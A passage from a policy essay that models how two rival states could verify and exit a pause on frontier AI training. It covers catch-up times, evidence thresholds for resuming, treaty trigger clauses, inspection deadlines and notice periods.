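where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when A halts. For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, u is about 3.9. B then closes 41 per cent of the gap in the first three months, 28 per cent in the next three, 19 per cent in the three after that, and 12 per cent in the last three. Near the end there is hardly anything left to learn from A.

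A can rely on this only if B really does depend on copying. Gan also calculated what happens if B is still six months behind but does more of the work itself:

| Share of B's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time in month 24 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 5.74 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 3.55 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.60 |
| 0% | 6.0 | 1.71 |

At 41 per cent, a three-month restart would be too slow in month 24 even if A discovered the run on the day it began. A can learn very little about whether a restart would be fast enough from the size of B's lag, since the lag is six months in every row.

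#### Estimates for the United States and China

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones, but they disagree about the trend. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. In July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

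An October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence made the gap look much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But a difference in points on one benchmark doesn't measure how many months of work separate the two. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American labs were making their models harder to copy.

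All of these compare models that already exist. The most useful estimate of how much Chinese developers copy is in ChinaTalk, which estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. It builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The institute calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing capacity as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces that lead by about six and a half months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin and comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

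ChinaTalk suspects the true benefit is somewhat larger, since a follower can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and learn which research ideas worked. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter controls, also says democracies have a substantial lead in computing capacity.

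The figure of 13 or 14 months describes how far behind Chinese models would be if there had been less to copy while the American laboratories kept moving, so it is not the time they would need to catch up. It does support the general claim that a halted United States would be harder to catch than a six-month lag suggests. But a pause would leave existing American models on the market, so Chinese developers could keep learning from them for a while.

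The new defences against distillation make B's catch-up time less certain. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 per cent fall in the data distillers collect, though the company expects them to find ways around its safeguards. If diffusion weakens and B's own research stays the same, B takes longer to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If Chinese laboratories keep pace despite the defences, they probably depended less on copying than the estimates imply, and A has less time than it thought.

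In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, but the condition for safe waiting gives a partial one. If A needs three months to detect training and three more to restart, then throughout the pause it needs a lead that would take B more than six months to close. A government that doesn't know its own detection time and restart delay can't tell whether its lead is large enough, and may well conclude that no lead would be.

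### Can an overtaken leader recover?

Gan's own simulation suggests that a side can be overtaken during a pause and still finish first. B cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and passes A's frozen level after a year. A does nothing until the pause ends, but is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

Once B is ahead, it has no one to copy, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as A's could be at the same level and date. A has meanwhile been installing chips for three years. Under Gan's assumptions, A now has 64 times its original capacity and completes in 3.6 months development that would have taken 18 months at the start.

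The AI Futures Project warns that computing capacity left unused under an international agreement could make progress extremely fast once the agreement collapsed. Winning that way would be alarming, because A would have three more years of safety research to draw on but very little time to test each new model before building the next. The recovery also depends on A's much stronger research. A rival with as much computing capacity as A would not fall back in the same way.

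A's loss from being overtaken therefore depends on what B can do with a temporary lead. In Gan's game, such a lead is valuable in itself, for instance because B could use its better models before either side reached the final stage. If only the final stage mattered, B's secret advance would not decide the outcome in this scenario, and A could safely wait much longer than 5.74 months. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. B could do lasting damage in a few months with a model that was much better at breaking into computer networks, but probably not with a slightly better programming assistant.

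If the game used the much higher risks from Gan's simulations, A would do better to let B advance during the first six months than to respond by racing. B could work this out, so A's threat to restart would not deter B, however good A's inspectors were.

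## How strong must the evidence be, and how could a pledge say so?

How sure must A be that B will break the pause before it resumes? That depends on how much each mistake would cost A, and on how likely A is to catch B in time. Four quantities are enough for a rough answer:

- p is the chance that B will really advance, meaning that it will do covered training.
- q is the chance that A detects an advance early enough to answer it.
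- F is what A loses from a false alarm.
- M is what A loses from a missed advance.

A's expected losses are then:

| | B was going to stay paused | B was going to advance |
|---|---|---|
| A resumes now | F | 0 |
| A waits | 0 | (1 − q)M |

If B was going to advance anyway, A loses nothing by resuming, since the only possible outcomes were a race or something worse. If A waits and detects B's advance in time, it restarts and ends up in the same race. A loses M only if it detects the advance too late.

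So resuming has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected loss of p(1 − q)M. A should resume only if

p > F / (F + (1 − q)M).

F should be counted even when the danger is a rival's superintelligence. If it were ignored, A could avoid every missed advance by never pausing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) similarly points out that, in checking for errors generally, a checker who faces no penalty for false alarms can catch every error by rejecting everything.

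With the payoffs from Gan's game, F is 1.5 and M is 0.4. M is small because a country that restarts recovers strategic control worth 1.2 but loses 0.8 to development costs and extra risk of catastrophe. The lowest chance of detection that deters cheating in that game is 32 per cent, so the threshold is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.68 × 0.4), or about 85 per cent.

Being overtaken could be much worse than Gan assumes, perhaps because B could dictate terms to A for good. Setting M at 6 to reflect this lowers the threshold to about 27 per cent. If A's inspectors are also good enough to make q 0.9, the threshold rises to about 71 per cent. All of these inputs are illustrative.

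Two ministers in A could therefore read the same intelligence report, agree that B is 50 per cent likely to cheat, and give opposite advice. The one who puts M at 6 would advise resuming, while the one who puts it at 0.4 would advise waiting. They disagree about what a lead in AI is worth, so more spying on B would settle their argument only if it moved both their estimates of B's likelihood of cheating below 27 per cent or above 85 per cent.

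The minister who puts M at 6 should also explain why, because the reason affects the threshold. In Gan's formulas, M reaches 6 if strategic control is worth about 23 instead of 4. But a country that values control so highly also loses more when a false alarm raises the risk of a catastrophe in which nobody controls anything, so F rises to 4.3 and the threshold is 51 per cent instead of 27. The threshold is 27 per cent only if being overtaken is a disaster in itself. If a race is dangerous enough, M is negative, and A should stay paused however sure it is of B's plans.

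A government can also easily overestimate q. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of the weakest check, since a cheater will look for the easiest way to avoid detection. If inspectors would find 95 per cent of covered runs in declared data centres but only 30 per cent of those in hidden ones, A should set q near 30 per cent. It can set q higher if hidden data centres are impractical for the cheater for other reasons, such as cost.

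### What an announcement does to A's estimate

Suppose A put p at 5 per cent before B announced anything. To update that estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability, A should ask how much more likely the announcement would be from a cheater than from a party that means to comply. The figures in the next two examples are illustrative.

In a hypothetical group of 100 rivals like B, 5 intend to cheat. Sixty per cent of the cheaters and 40 per cent of the others would publish a vague plan to lead the world in AI, so a cheater is 1.5 times as likely to publish one as an honest rival. That makes 3 cheaters and 38 honest rivals with such a plan, so if B publishes one, the chance that it is a cheater is 3 in 41, or about 7 per cent.

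Suppose B announces that it will begin pretraining a forbidden model in January, despite its pledge. Half of the cheaters might say this, against 2 per cent of the others, so the statement is 25 times as likely from a cheater. Among 100 rivals, 2.5 cheaters and 1.9 honest ones would say it, so the chance that B is cheating rises to about 57 per cent. The chance is no higher because some who announce such plans don't carry them out. A minister may be bluffing to get concessions, or a laboratory may be trying to provoke A.

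The next table shows how much evidence A would need, starting from 5 per cent, to reach each threshold.

| M | q | Resume only if p exceeds | How many times likelier the evidence must be from a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 85% | 105 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 97% | 713 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 27% | 7 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 71% | 48 |

The vague plan falls far short of justifying resumption in every row. For it to justify resuming at the lower detection rate, M would have to be about 28, nearly 19 times F. The explicit plan justifies resuming only in the third row.

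The starting estimate matters a great deal. A government that began at 20 per cent would reach 27 per cent after the vague plan, just over the threshold in the third row, and 86 per cent after the explicit one, just over the threshold in the first. But a government that already puts the chance at 20 per cent has most of its case before B announces anything, perhaps because B has cheated before. It should say that its case rests mainly on this earlier evidence rather than on the announcement.

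Repetition can also mislead A. If ten agencies in B publish vague plans and A counts each one as fresh evidence, its estimate climbs from 5 per cent to 75. But if all ten were carrying out one order from the head of government, A learns little from the other nine plans. A vague plan could even be slight evidence that B is honest, because some cheaters would avoid drawing attention to their AI programmes, as Japan did with its battleships. If a cheater were only 0.8 times as likely as an honest rival to publish the plan, A's estimate should fall from 5 per cent to 4.

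### Three clauses a drafter could write

The drafters of a pledge can decide in advance what each side may do in response to an announcement, even though rival governments will not agree on values for p, q, F and M to put in it.

#### Ignore announcements

The pledge could say that no statement about future activity frees either party to resume. This rule is short, and under it neither side can use the other's speeches as an excuse. Companies could keep publishing their plans. For vague plans, the rule gives the same answer as the formula.

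It fails when B's government renounces the pledge on television and names the day training will start. At 57 per cent, with M at 6 and q at 0.32, A expects to lose about 2.3 by waiting and 0.65 by resuming. A government that saw its position this way would probably break the clause, and B could then say A had broken the pause first.

#### Demand an explanation

The pledge could instead let either party demand an explanation of any announcement that might describe covered training. Both sides would stay paused until a deadline passed. American sales law has a similar rule for buyers and sellers who doubt that the other side will perform.

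But if B is cheating, it can easily reply that its new centre will only serve customers, and it gains whatever time the correspondence takes. So the clause needs to ask for something A can check, and company statements are a poor substitute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. It concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone.

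Satellite images can't show what the chips are for either, so A would want inspectors inside B's centre and a record of what its chips were doing. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could add up to a lot of computing power.

A party could also abuse the clause by questioning everything its rival says. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits this by capping surprise inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

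#### Let some announcements end the pause

Finally, the pledge could treat an announcement as a trigger if it meets five conditions:

1. It is specific. It names a model or a training run, and gives a date and an approximate size.
2. It is authorised. It comes from somebody who can order the run, and B's government has not overruled that person.
3. It is funded. The developer has the money and the chips, or has signed for them.
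4. It is hard to reverse. Backing out would cost a great deal.
5. It is contrary to the pledge. What it describes is covered training.

The fifth condition does most to separate cheaters from honest rivals. The other four exclude boasts, bluffs and speeches by people who control nothing, but a fully paid-for data centre that will serve old models meets all four, and an honest B would build it as readily as a dishonest one. A numerical limit makes the fifth condition much easier to apply. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, so A could compare the training compute of an announced model with that limit. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much.

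But B's officials would read the same list. If they wanted to cheat, they could avoid the trigger by leaving out the date, or by waiting until the week before the run to sign the last contract. The clause would then be triggered by rivals who had decided to leave openly, but not by those who were hiding their plans.

Making the conditions stricter lets more cheaters escape detection, and A can estimate how many. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* treats evidence as a noisy reading that tends to be higher when something is wrong. Suppose cheating raises the average reading by two standard deviations. If A sets the trigger so that 5 per cent of honest rivals set it off, 36 per cent of cheaters escape. If A lowers the share of honest rivals who set it off to 1 per cent, 63 per cent of cheaters escape. With twice as much independent evidence, only 31 per cent would escape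 at that 1 per cent setting, so A may gain more by negotiating for better access than by arguing over the wording.

A drafter can combine the last two clauses, so that a doubtful announcement leads to a question and an open renunciation acts as a trigger. A trigger allows A to resume but does not require it to, so a minister who puts M at 0.4 could still advise waiting at 57 per cent.

### How long should B have to answer?

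Scher and colleagues based the five-day deadline in their draft on the ten-day deadline in the Chemical Weapons Convention, halving it because AI can change so quickly. They think even five days may be too long. If the governing council then calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The 24 hours begin only after the council has agreed, and reaching agreement could take much longer than the inspection.

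These times are reasonable for a laboratory that owns enough chips to start next week. They are tighter than necessary for a building that will open in a year, because B may need to collect answers from several companies and A loses little by giving B 30 days. Late in a pause, though, A may have less than three months to detect a run, so 30 days is a long wait. A pledge could base the deadline on the announced starting date, for instance five days if training could begin within three months and 30 days otherwise.

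#### What does a refusal show?

How strongly a refused inspection suggests cheating depends on how often an honest government would refuse. Suppose that, after B announces a vague plan, A puts the chance that B is cheating at 7 per cent. A asks to send inspectors to the new data centre, and B says no. Honest governments have commercial and military secrets too, so suppose 20 per cent of them would refuse, compared with 60 per cent of cheaters. A's estimate then rises to only 19 per cent. Japan relied on this ambiguity in 1938 when it said that withholding information proved nothing.

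Now suppose both parties have agreed to such visits in advance and settled how inspectors will protect secrets, so that only 2 per cent of honest governments would refuse. The same refusal would then raise A's estimate to 70 per cent. It would also lower q, because A's inspectors could not enter the building, and a lower q reduces the threshold. These percentages are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but in general a duty to answer should make silence much more informative.

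Consent to inspection is weaker evidence, because a cheater that planned to train somewhere else would willingly show A this building. If 40 per cent of cheaters would let the inspectors in, compared with 80 per cent of honest governments, consent lowers A's estimate of the chance of cheating from 7 per cent to 4.

A could also hear from people inside B's laboratories. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers who report planned violations as well as actual ones, and having other countries offer them asylum. An engineer who had seen the training schedule would know more about B's intentions than someone who had only read a press release.

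### Staying ready without training

A can wait for better evidence if it can restart quickly. Suppose B could catch up in 5.74 months, as in month 24 of Gan's pause, and A's inspectors take two months on average to find a covered run. A has a 75 per cent chance of finding the run in time if it needs three months to restart, and a 91 per cent chance if it needs one. With F at 1.5 and M at 6, the shorter restart time raises the threshold for resuming from 50 per cent to 73 per cent. B's explicit announcement left A's estimate at 57 per cent, so A should resume if it needs three months to restart but wait if it needs only one.

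A fast restart helps little if the inspectors are slow. If monitoring is limited to what Gan's countries would pay for, saving the same two months raises the threshold only from 23 to 25 per cent.

Much of the preparation would not be covered training:

- A could keep its chips running for customers and write, in advance, the plan for moving them to training.
- Laboratories could store their data, software and partly trained models under seal, with inspectors holding a copy of the inventory.
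- Engineers could practise on runs below the limit.
- The government could draft the orders and contracts that a restart would need, and leave them unsigned.

A skilled team is the hardest thing to preserve. Safety research would keep engineers working on large models, and it might also make the pause last longer. In Gan's example, if both sides verifiably do the same safety research, the pause remains worth its monitoring costs until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. That gain disappears if checking the research raises monitoring costs by more than 27 per cent.

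To keep such preparations from alarming the other side, a pledge could list the permitted ones and require each party to declare them. It would also have to define what counts as practice, because enough small runs could teach engineers how to train a better large model. Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training even when it needs very little computing power.

### Four months' notice

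If the pledge has an exit clause, the length of the notice period affects how strong A's evidence will be when A has to decide.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months for leaving the agreement. He wants members to be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead of an outside state that used to be far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. According to the Epoch AI figures he cites, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest that anybody has completed a frontier data centre is about four, and he chose the notice period to match that record. Four months is fairly short by the standards of international law, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

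The fastest build appears to be xAI's Colossus, finished in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it needs around 300 megawatts of power, and says one to two years is more typical. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So four months is a cautious choice for the newcomer Finke imagines. He warns that the four-month figure would have to change if construction became much faster, and that it assumes the members cannot otherwise prevent or predict the newcomer's growth.

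B, by contrast, is inside the pause and already owns chips, so it could start a covered run without building anything. If A had to give four months' notice after discovering such a run, B would have four months of training before A could begin. A trigger should therefore release A from the pause immediately, and the notice period should apply only to a party that leaves without a trigger.

The notice period matters more if B's plan depends on a new building. Suppose B announces a centre that will open in 12 months. A wants to be at full speed by then, and needs three months to restart after its notice expires.

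| Notice period | Last moment for A to give notice |
|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke) | 5 months after the announcement |
| 6 months (as in the ABM Treaty) | 3 months after the announcement |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues) | 3 months before the announcement |

A short notice period lets A wait for contracts and inspections before it decides, but if the period is long, A has to decide while it knows little and may give notice just to be safe.

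There is a good case for long waiting periods too. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that they discourage states from leaving suddenly to take advantage of the others, and so make states readier to join. They also give governments time to change their minds or be replaced. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the treaty's terms delayed its exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. The country rejoined 107 days later. However, a long wait is much easier to accept in a climate agreement than in a pause on AI, because a rival can't do irreversible harm to the climate in four months.

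### Trying the clauses on three announcements

Suppose B publishes a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2035, its investors pledge 300 billion dollars for data centres, and its largest laboratory publishes a roadmap that says it will begin pretraining a model above the limit in January. The five conditions give these answers:

| Condition | National plan | Investment pledge | Laboratory roadmap |
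|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | No | Sites and sums, but no model | Model, date and size |
| Authorised | By the government | By investors | By the laboratory; the government has not spoken |
| Funded | Not until parliament votes | Partly | Yes, it owns the chips |
| Hard to reverse | No | Once the money is spent | No |
| Contrary to the pledge | No | Unknown | Yes |

#### The national plan

A clause that ignores announcements and a clause with five conditions both leave A paused. Under the clause that allows questions, A could ask B whether "lead" includes any covered training during the pause. B can easily say no, which would tell A little but give it a written answer to hold against B later. If B's government refuses to rule out covered training, A has more reason to worry than the plan alone gave it.

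#### The investment pledge

Demanding an explanation is most useful for an investment pledge, because the missing fact is what the computers are for. That remains unclear even once a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and will have 351 by early 2028. It also mentions an unconfirmed report that a second phase could expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings. If China were party to a pause, the second phase would fail at least the first and fifth conditions, though a rival might be tempted to react to the 50 buildings. The whole site now has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

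Inspectors could start work before B's centre opened. Epoch AI normally assumes that 150 days pass between the completion of a data centre's roof and its first operation, while workers install the racks and the network. If the pledge let A's inspectors in from the day the roof was finished, they would have about five months to see how B was connecting the chips and to set up their equipment. A could use satellite images to judge roughly when to send them, although the sharpest images are available only occasionally.

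#### The laboratory roadmap

The roadmap describes a training run that would plainly breach the pause, on chips the laboratory already has. But it fails the condition that a plan be hard to reverse, because a single order could cancel the run at any time before January. That condition suits buildings and contracts, but applying it to training runs would exempt the most alarming of the three announcements.

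Drafters could replace it with a test of what B's government does. A would demand that the government stop the run, and the government would have five days to do so publicly and let inspectors confirm it. If it did, A would know that the laboratory spoke only for itself. If the government stayed silent for five days, it would be treated as having adopted the laboratory's plan, and A could resume. B's laboratories could still use the clause to cause a crisis whenever they liked, but B's government could end it within a week.

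A hardware roadmap is harder to classify, because its status depends on what the pledge bans. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip with a new stacked design to arrive in 2030. The pledge between A and B forbids only certain training and research on models, so B may design such a chip, and A could at most ask about it. Scher and colleagues would ban the design of more efficient AI chips, partly because such chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide. The same roadmap would therefore be a plan to break the rules of their treaty.
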